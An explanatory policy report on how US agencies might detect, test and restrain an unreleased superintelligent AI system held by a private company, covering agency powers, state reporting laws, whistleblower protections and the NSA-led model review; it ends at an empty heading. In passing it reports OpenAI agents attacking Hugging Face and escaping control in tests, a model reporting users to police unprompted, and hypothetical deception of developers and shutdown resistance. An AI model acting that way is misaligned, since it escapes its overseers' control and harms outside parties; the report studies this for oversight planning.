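# How Governments Would Assess and Respond to a Superintelligent AI System Built by a Private Company

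## What is being imagined, and which agencies would face it?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every cognitive task. As of early December 2026, no company has announced one. If one appears, it will probably come first from an American company, since most of the leading developers are American. National security officials would then have to assess, and perhaps restrain, a system that the government neither built nor owns.

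A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that matches human experts across the full range of cognitive tasks. Many writers blur the two terms. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, use AGI for both human-level and superhuman systems. They also call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", which makes it harder for officials to plan for than a missile launch, which everyone will agree has happened. A company might pass the AGI threshold without noticing, or notice and have no test that would convince an outsider.

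A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Training one takes months on thousands of specialised chips and produces files containing the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable computers can run the model without help from the company that trained it. Internal deployment means that a company uses a model for its own work before releasing it, or without releasing it at all.

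### The test case

Suppose a US company has trained a superintelligent system and runs it in domestic data centres. Staff have used it internally for some weeks, mostly to write software and design the company's next models. It has beaten the company's best people at every kind of work they have given it, including finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software, which staff have tried only in closed tests. Senior managers and the researchers who work with the system know what they have, but the company has not released or announced it, and nobody has told the government. The company does not know whether the system shares the aims its operators gave it or only behaves well while they watch. It also does not know whether anyone has copied the weights, how far the system's abilities extend beyond the work tried so far, or how many months behind the nearest rival is.

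These details are invented, and some of them greatly affect what a government could do. For instance, if a foreign intelligence service already had the weights, it would be too late to lock down the company's servers. The lack of a release also matters. In a pre-release review, the government tests a model before the company offers it to others, so a company that plans no release has no obvious date by which to ask for a review.

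### How near AI stood in December 2026

By December 2026 AI had outdone the best humans on some famous mathematics problems but still failed at a lot of ordinary technical work. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Two weeks later an internal model at OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology (GeekRadar, December 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*). Outsiders learned what that model could do because OpenAI chose to publish. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents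 completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. Agents that fail at about half of such tasks are well short of the test case, though the success rate had doubled from 23% in March.

Forecasters disagree about how long the rest will take. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil was much more doubtful in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He gave about a 20% chance of a runaway acceleration that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. The two forecasts concern slightly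 different events, but even the bottom of the first range is well above Erdil's figure, and for a deadline a year earlier. Still, a security planner could not ignore a one-in-five chance within about two years. Mitre and Predd reason similarly without committing to a date. They accept that timelines are uncertain, and argue that a government which assumes AGI away risks being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

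### The official "Super Intelligence"

Since September 2026 the US government has used almost the same word for something far broader. On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows its definition from existing law. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The system in the test case meets this definition, but a spam filter plausibly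 does too, so the official term does not help distinguish between them.

The order does not change the reach of any law. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that statutes, regulations and existing contracts keep their old wording unless Congress or an agency amends them. The order also requires the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition of SI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that he has 60 days, which makes the deadline 28 November, counting from the date of signing. A new definition could narrow the term to something like the industry's meaning, but the White House's stated reasons suggest otherwise, since they apply the term to today's systems.

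Other parts of government have kept the older usage, so the word now has two meanings in Washington. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) treats as a ban on one type of AI. Under the executive branch's definition, the proposal would appear to ban even spam filters. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for frontier language models at or near the level the word originally described. Giella also reports that California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Federal usage is inconsistent too. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, its AI supply chain initiative, calls the project a flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times.

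Official statements about Super Intelligence therefore give no information about the test case. Trump's promise that America will continue to lead the world in it is about the whole AI industry, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact that AI companies signed on the day of the order. This broad usage may also make warnings less clear. An official who needed to warn colleagues about a system like the one in the test case would have no official term reserved for it, and a memo headed "Super Intelligence" could just as easily be about a chatbot for a benefits office.

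### Who may do what

No US agency is specifically responsible for dealing with a dangerous AI system in private hands. The work would fall to bodies that Congress and presidents created for other purposes. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave several of them new duties, mainly in cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. The table sets out what each body may do and where its authority ends in the test case.

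| Body | What it may do | Where its authority runs out |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Advises the president and coordinates the departments; its staff would convene the first meetings | Has no investigators or forces of its own; the president decides |
| National Security Agency (NSA), with its AI Security Center | Collects foreign signals intelligence and protects classified and military networks; its director decides which models are covered frontier models, meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber capability; the Center works with companies on protecting AI from theft and tampering | Generally needs a court order to target Americans, and has no general right to inspect a company's models |
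| Director of National Intelligence | Sets priorities for the intelligence agencies and brings their analysis together for the president | Has no police powers and does not regulate companies |
| FBI | Investigates federal crimes and foreign spying inside the United States; can interview staff and, with a warrant, search premises and seize data | Needs legal grounds for a search, and training a powerful model is not in itself a federal crime |
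| Pentagon (the "Department of War" in current official usage) | Buys AI and sets contract terms; can issue a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that restricts government use of a supplier; conducts military cyber operations | Has most influence over companies that want its business; the law limits the use of soldiers as police at home |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Orders civilian federal agencies to fix security flaws; warns and helps the operators of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure | Can mostly only advise private companies |
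| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Tests models for dangerous capabilities by agreement with their developers | Cannot compel a company to hand over a model |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Licenses exports of chips, software and technical know-how; can send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports | Needs an export to control, such as a transfer abroad or to a foreign national; American staff using the system at home export nothing |

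Most agencies in the table have either the expertise to assess the system or the legal power to compel the company, but not both. CAISI and the NSA employ people who could work out what the system can do, but neither agency can simply order the company to hand it over. The FBI can obtain a warrant if it has grounds for one, but agents who seized a copy of the weights would still need someone else's engineers and computers to run them. A useful response would require several agencies to act together quickly on a subject that few of their leaders know well.

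The National Security Council normally handles coordination of that kind, but a second body has also had a claim to the job since 4 October 2026, when Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead what he called the "Super Intelligence Force". ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the head of the federal personnel office, Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

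One clear advantage of this arrangement in the test case is that a warning would reach policymakers more directly, because the official who oversees the intelligence agencies also chairs the group that makes AI policy. It is less clear how far the group could agree on a response. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes rival camps. Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary model reviews, which have already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Michael and the presidential adviser David Sacks worry more about slowing the companies down. Kupor, who co-chairs the group, told Curi that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else, but also suggested that AI regulation might end up divided among agencies.

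The task force is also temporary. According to Curi, it has 120 days, which would run out around the start of February 2027. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that it is concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that task force officials have met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

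### Why private ownership matters

People often compare advanced AI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Private companies did much of that work too; DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford. But the Army directed the project, and the government paid for it and owned the main plants and the material they produced. The War Department therefore already knew about the first bomb when it exploded in July 1945, and had not needed a company's permission to examine it.

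In the test case, the people who understand the system work for the company. They know how they trained it and which odd behaviours to watch for, and much of that knowledge is probably not written down. The state could hire some of them or compel some to talk, but they could also resign. The computers belong to the company or its commercial suppliers, and the government's supercomputers are much smaller than the largest private clusters. The weights are stored on the company's servers. Seizing those servers would give officials a copy of the system but not the staff who know how to run it safely, and it would not show whether other copies existed.

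The company also does not depend on public money, unlike the builders of the atomic bomb. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. In the same week, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who invest on that scale expect a return, and a company with a superintelligent system would be under heavy pressure to use it.

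The state still has power over the company, which needs electricity, imported chips and the protection of American courts, and whose executives live under American law. But the state lacks knowledge at first, and current policy leaves companies to gather much of it. Curi reports that Kupor and other officials believe outside audits and direct reporting to company boards, backed by securities law, can rival traditional government oversight. That depends on bad news reaching the company's leaders and then people outside the company. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings reached the executives, but the public learned of them from the newspaper.

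## How would officials find out that the system exists?

In the test case, nobody has told the government. Officials might still learn of the system from the company, a legally required report, an employee, or their own observations. Most existing channels take effect after a release or an accident, and the company has not yet released the system or had an accident.

### Voluntary disclosure

Officials would learn of the system most easily if the company told them. Washington has depended on companies' openness since 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, test their models before public release. The company in the test case has not reached that stage, but companies sometimes volunteer alarming news before then, as Anthropic did with its model Mythos in 2026.

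In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers found that voluntary sharing had worked so far but could weaken as candour became more damaging to developers. Their main example is Claude Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed that this model, when prompts encouraged it to take initiative, often tried to contact the police or journalists about serious misconduct by users. Critics attacked the company, and tests later found similar behaviour in several rival models. A developer that looks for faults and publishes them can therefore seem to have the riskier product. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* also cites a report that lawyers had advised one frontier developer against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might create liability or invite regulation. The researchers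 expect competition to discourage sharing too.

One bout of bad publicity and one second-hand account of legal advice are fairly thin evidence for a trend. Companies also benefit from sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2025 that CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against misuse, and Anthropic credited the two institutes with improving its wider security. Federal agencies also know things about weapons and foreign spies that a company cannot easily learn elsewhere. Reviews of models before release have since become more common.

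A company with a superintelligent system would have stronger reasons both to tell the government and to delay. It would badly want help keeping foreign intelligence services out, and its executives would not want officials to hear the news from somebody else. But by telling the government, they might lose control of the most valuable thing they own. They could also delay for a respectable reason, which is that they did not yet understand what they had.

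### What the reporting laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) comes closest of any American law to requiring a report. In force since January 2026, it covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including sending the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. "Catastrophic" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

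New York's RAISE Act copies much of this but is not yet in force. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the act sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gives the state's Department of Financial Services power to write further rules.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. A code of practice sets out the details. Egan and colleagues report that most major US developers signed it, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only one chapter. However, the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. Its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others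 or affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that a system which writes the company's commercial software is essential to its products, but the company would probably argue the opposite and not notify the Commission in the meantime.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
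| Reports on internal use | Summaries of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule | None for purely internal use |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risks | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
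| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose the company in the test case fully complies with SB 53. It has used the system for some weeks, so its next quarterly summary could be two months away. The summary must cover risk but need not describe the system's capabilities. It goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict it to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly allows California to forward incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries on internal use. According to Davis Polk, New York's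 regulator is allowed to share such summaries with other government bodies, so from January the federal government may receive one sooner from New York than from California.

It is also unclear whether the company has had an incident to report. Under SB 53, theft of the weights and loss of control count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The system in the test case may fit this description, but the company does not know, and the 15 days start only when the company discovers the incident.

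The penalties are small for companies of this size. Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The same amendments made the assessments of internal use confidential, so outsiders can check only what companies must publish. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. Nobody outside the state government could make a similar complaint about a missing summary of the confidential assessments.

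### What an accident brought out

California's SB 53 faced its first hard test in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, over roughly two and a half days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply, and that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, regards the narrower law as a mistake. The law probably did not apply because the attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

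California learned more by questioning OpenAI directly. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed the company on September 30 and sued it in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI, when questioned, admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, though it had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. No court has tested the claim yet. If the numbers are right, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents to the public.

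Federal officials can ask too. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was about to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The Commission can order companies to answer written questions about their business without accusing them of anything, so it is one of the few federal bodies that could demand an answer about an unreleased model. But officials would first have to think of asking. California began investigating OpenAI only after the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The company in the test case has given nobody a similar reason to investigate.

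### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

As of early December 2026, the federal government had not overridden state AI laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 threatened to sue states over what it called "the most onerous and excessive" ones, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could override one, and SB 53 expressly gives way if it does. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed suspending state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither has become law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm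 elections, though they think the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, no American law would require a company to report on its internal use of a frontier model. Davis Polk found no federal standard for reporting AI incidents when New York finished its law in the spring.

### The federal rule of 2023

For about 15 months, the federal government had a rule that applied to unreleased models. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 invoked section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. The section lets the president order studies of an industry and subpoena information needed for national defence. Agencies normally use it to survey suppliers, and Egan and colleagues count 17 such surveys between 2018 and 2024.

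Biden's executive order made reporting a continuing duty. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to describe the work to the Commerce Department, explain how it protected the training run and the weights, and hand over the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished that rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025.

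This duty would have fitted the test case better than anything now in force, because it applied from the time a company planned to train a model. Officials would have known months ahead that a very large training run was coming. But they would have depended on the company's own tests to learn what the model could do, and those tests might not have measured abilities that nobody expected.

Critics objected that Biden had stretched a law about military supply into peacetime regulation of private companies, with no emergency to justify it. A system like the one in the test case would weaken that objection considerably, but the president would have to know about the system to cite it. A more practical problem is that Congress let the authority behind section 705 lapse on 30 September 2025 and had not renewed it a month later, when the CNAS researchers finished their report. They recommend that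 the White House prepare a plan for mandatory reporting in advance and consider other legal bases.

Any new rule would have to define whom it covers, and training compute may be a poor test. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a developer using a model above the compute threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then training a stronger model that falls below it. This could happen within months at the company in the test case, which already uses its system to design its next models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering companies based on their total spending on AI research or computing, rather than the compute used to train any single model. They also expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when developers find them hardest to measure, which is another reason not to wait for a release.

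### Employees who speak out

Many people inside the company know about the system, and any of them could call the FBI. How much the law would protect them depends on their job and what they report.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the appropriate people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's safety provisions or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer who only uses the system to write code would probably not qualify, and late amendments to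 the bill removed contractors. Other Californian employees have general protection when they report a breach of the law, but training a superintelligent system does not break any law.

Whistleblowers have less protection elsewhere. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would protect people who report substantial dangers from AI, even if nobody had broken a law, but it had not advanced by that November. Egan and colleagues argue that such protection matters most when the government relies on voluntary reporting, partly because a company that expects its staff to talk has less to gain from staying silent.

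Companies can discourage such reports by firing staff or by having them sign restrictive agreements. Egan and colleagues cite high-profile firings at Google, Meta and OpenAI as evidence that technology companies will retaliate against staff who raise concerns. They also describe a 2024 letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, in which anonymous OpenAI employees alleged that the company's hiring contracts and exit papers required staff to give up their rights to whistleblower rewards and to tell the company about any contact with government regulators. After a public backlash, OpenAI released former employees from these agreements.

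SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making a protected report, though a duty to inform the company might not count as preventing one. The law protects reports only to public authorities and people within the company. An employee in the test case would therefore be safer going straight to a federal agency than to an outside expert, though the expert might understand the warning much sooner.

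### Contracts, chips and electricity

Government contracts mostly show officials what they have bought. The Pentagon signed $200 million contracts with leading AI companies in July 2025, which gave it access to their products. It could use such contracts to require notice of any much stronger model in internal use, and this might be the quickest way to learn about those models from companies that want the business. But a contract could also keep information from officials. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a secrecy clause agreed with a federal agency might prevent a report to the state. The outside auditors that leading companies have agreed to hire may become another source, depending on what they are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to tell.

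Large data centres are hard to hide, but finding them would not show officials that a company had built a superintelligent system. Chip makers know who buys their products, utilities know which customers draw hundreds of megawatts, and the research group Epoch AI estimates the size of individual sites from satellite images and building permits. However, a company serving hundreds of millions of customers needs huge data centres whether or not it has built such a system. A long training run may draw power more steadily than customer traffic, which rises and falls with the time of day, but electricity use doesn't show how capable the resulting system is. If the advance came from a better algorithm, the company may not have bought any unusual hardware.

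The company's behaviour might offer better clues, such as a burst of scientific results or products that suddenly improve faster than those of competitors. An analyst could reasonably suspect from these that the system exists. In 2026, though, several companies were producing startling results at once, so one more company doing so would not have stood out much.

### What intelligence agencies may not do at home

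If a Chinese lab had built the system, the NSA could intercept the lab's communications or break into its servers, and the CIA could try to recruit its engineers. Neither agency would need a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners abroad. The U.S. government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects", and a later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders intelligence collection on foreign AI.

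An American company has three layers of protection against the same treatment.

- **The Fourth Amendment** forbids unreasonable searches and covers business premises as well as homes. Officials generally need a warrant based on probable cause. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that a president who wants to wiretap a domestic group on national security grounds needs one too.
- **The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act** of 1978 set up a secret court that can authorise wiretaps and searches inside the country. To get an order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A US company working for its own shareholders is neither.
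- **Executive Order 12333**, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs the intelligence agencies more generally. It bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the United States in order to learn about the domestic activities of "US persons", a term that includes most companies incorporated there. They may still read what the company publishes and accept what it chooses to give them.

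The FBI has more freedom to investigate, since domestic counterintelligence is its job. Under the attorney general's guidelines, its agents can open an "assessment" without evidence of wrongdoing, which lets them search public sources, ask for interviews and use informants. They need facts suggesting a crime or a threat to national security before they can demand certain phone, internet and financial records without a judge's approval, or apply for a warrant. In the test case, the FBI would most likely get involved because of a foreign attempt to steal the system's weights. It would treat the company as a victim, but its agents would soon want to know what the thieves were trying to steal.

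The US government has more legal freedom to spy on foreign labs than on American ones, but that does not always make foreign labs easier to watch. Officials may learn very little about a well-guarded lab in Hangzhou, while FBI agents can question people at a lab in San Francisco and will often get answers, though they need some reason to ask. The military's planning body for advanced AI has a similar difficulty. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes a committee of senior defence officials that Congress created in December 2025 to forecast AI development, assess adversaries' progress and plan for AGI. Its members can use secret intelligence about China, but for the leading American companies they depend largely on what those companies share.

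US agencies might therefore first hear of the system from abroad. If a foreign intelligence service discovered it, the NSA could lawfully intercept that service's officers discussing it. Analysts normally replace an American company's name with a generic label before circulating a report on such an intercept, and readers who need the name have to request it.

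## How would agencies test the system and judge what it can do?

Officials would first have to decide whether to believe reports about the system. The US government's main process for testing powerful models comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The process mainly tests for hacking ability.

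### What the order set up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build the process. They had to start with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and then choose the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored.

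Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that companies can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). That is true once a model is on the market. Before then, the NSA can hardly run its benchmark without access to the model, so the label also depends on the company's cooperation.

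The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and it can help officials choose those partners. The order does not say who counts as a trusted partner, but their early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so power companies and banks are plausible candidates.

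An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump refused to sign it in May, and some people in the industry wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is a short time to examine something new. In the test case, the company's own staff have had the system for some weeks and still do not know the limits of its abilities.

Under its final clause, the section cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the president could not have imposed such a scheme without authority from Congress. But the clause limits only this section of the order. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used separate powers to put export controls on two Anthropic models.

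### The framework the White House kept secret

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so outsiders expected to read the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies at a White House briefing the next day could not photograph or scan the document, and a September Axios *Scoop* (2026) reports that they were essentially relying on memory.

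Most of what is publicly known comes from people who attended. According to an August Axios *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as closed-source (the company keeps the weights to itself), state of the art and a national security risk, without clearly defining the last two. Various officials conduct the review, rather than a single agency. The model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access to it during the 30 days. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible.

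The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the NSA's activity to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that "we want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). Access could mean anything from an ordinary account to a copy running on government computers, and Kosiba did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased system.

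### What the process would miss

In the test case, the company could ignore the whole process without breaking any rule. It plans no release, so the 30-day period never begins. The system might qualify as a model "under development" that the company can ask about, but the company would have to make the request, and officials have said they prefer nearly finished models.

*Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, treats this as a loophole. It estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside leading companies were about two months ahead of anything public. It also gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a developer that has never released a model and about which the government therefore knows very little. The institute proposes three possible remedies:

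- Officials could interpret the voluntary framework as covering internal models as soon as they match or beat the company's previous best on the classified benchmark.
- The president could require leading companies to submit such models.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best internal models can do and how much computing power they devote to them.

Any of these would have applied to the system weeks ago. The first is the easiest to adopt, since it needs only a new reading of the existing words, but a company could still refuse. The second would face the objection from *Just Security* unless Congress passed a law or the White House found an existing one that fits. With monthly reports, officials would at least know which company to call, and reporting would burden companies much less than handing over a model.

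The limit on employees' access could also give companies a strong reason not to volunteer. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) infers from the limit that a company's own staff might lose some or all use of a model while officials examine it. A company that uses its superintelligent system to write its software and design its next models could therefore lose its most capable tool for a month while its rivals carried on.

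Even if the company cooperated, the answer would be rather uninformative. The system would surely exceed the cyber threshold, but so might a model that is very good at hacking and little else. The covered-model label does not show how far above the threshold a model is, and the benchmark does not measure whether it can design a pathogen, manipulate officials or build a better successor. The agencies could add tests for these abilities, but they would first need a reason to think that this covered model differed from the others.

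### Capability, intent and opportunity

Test scores would be only part of an intelligence assessment. Analysts commonly judge a threat by what an actor could do (capability), what it is trying to do (intent) and whether it has the chance to do it (opportunity). In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer expressed perceived threat as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. By that formula, an ally with many missiles poses almost no threat because its hostile intent is close to zero. A superintelligent system would be so capable that even a small doubt about its intent would make the estimated threat large.

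It is less obvious whose intent officials should estimate. The company's intent is the more familiar kind. Officials can interview executives and read whatever documents the company shares or a court makes it produce. They would probably find that the company wants to make money and stay ahead of its rivals. Neither aim is hostile, but either could lead the company to take risks with a system it does not understand.

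The model's "intent" can only mean a tendency to pursue some result across many situations, including those where its operators would object. Officials would not have to decide whether it wants anything in the human sense. They would have one advantage over analysts who study a foreign leader, because they could put copies of the model in the same situation a thousand times and see what each one did. But the model's statements about its aims are weak evidence, because a system that had learned to please its operators and one that was deceiving them would give much the same answers.

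Agencies would need to estimate the company's intent and the model's separately, because a combined estimate would hide the most important cases. A model may work against a careful company, or it may obey a reckless executive or a thief. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction, saying that governments must evaluate both what the worst people could do with the most advanced models and what could happen if a very capable model escaped control. These risks also need different remedies, since stronger security against theft does much less to stop a model that already has access to the company's systems.

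Opportunity is the easiest of the three to check. Engineers can list which networks the system can reach and which passwords it holds, and check whether anyone reviews the code it writes. In the test case its access would be worrying, because the system already works on the company's software and its next models. But the company could reduce that access in a day or two, long before anyone had agreed about capability or intent.

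### How analysts state what they believe

American intelligence agencies follow a common standard for expressing uncertainty, Intelligence Community Directive 203. It ties each phrase to a range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
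| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, as distinct from probability, describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. In January 2025, for example, the CIA judged a research-related origin for the COVID-19 pandemic more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence because the evidence was poor.

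Analysts might write in an estimate that the system is very likely better than any human at finding software flaws, and that they have high confidence in this judgement because they watched it find some. They might also write that there is a roughly even chance the system would resist being shut down, but that they have low confidence in this judgement. The president would probably receive both judgements on the same page, and a hurried reader could mistake the second for a finding when it is close to an admission of ignorance.

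### What a passed test is worth

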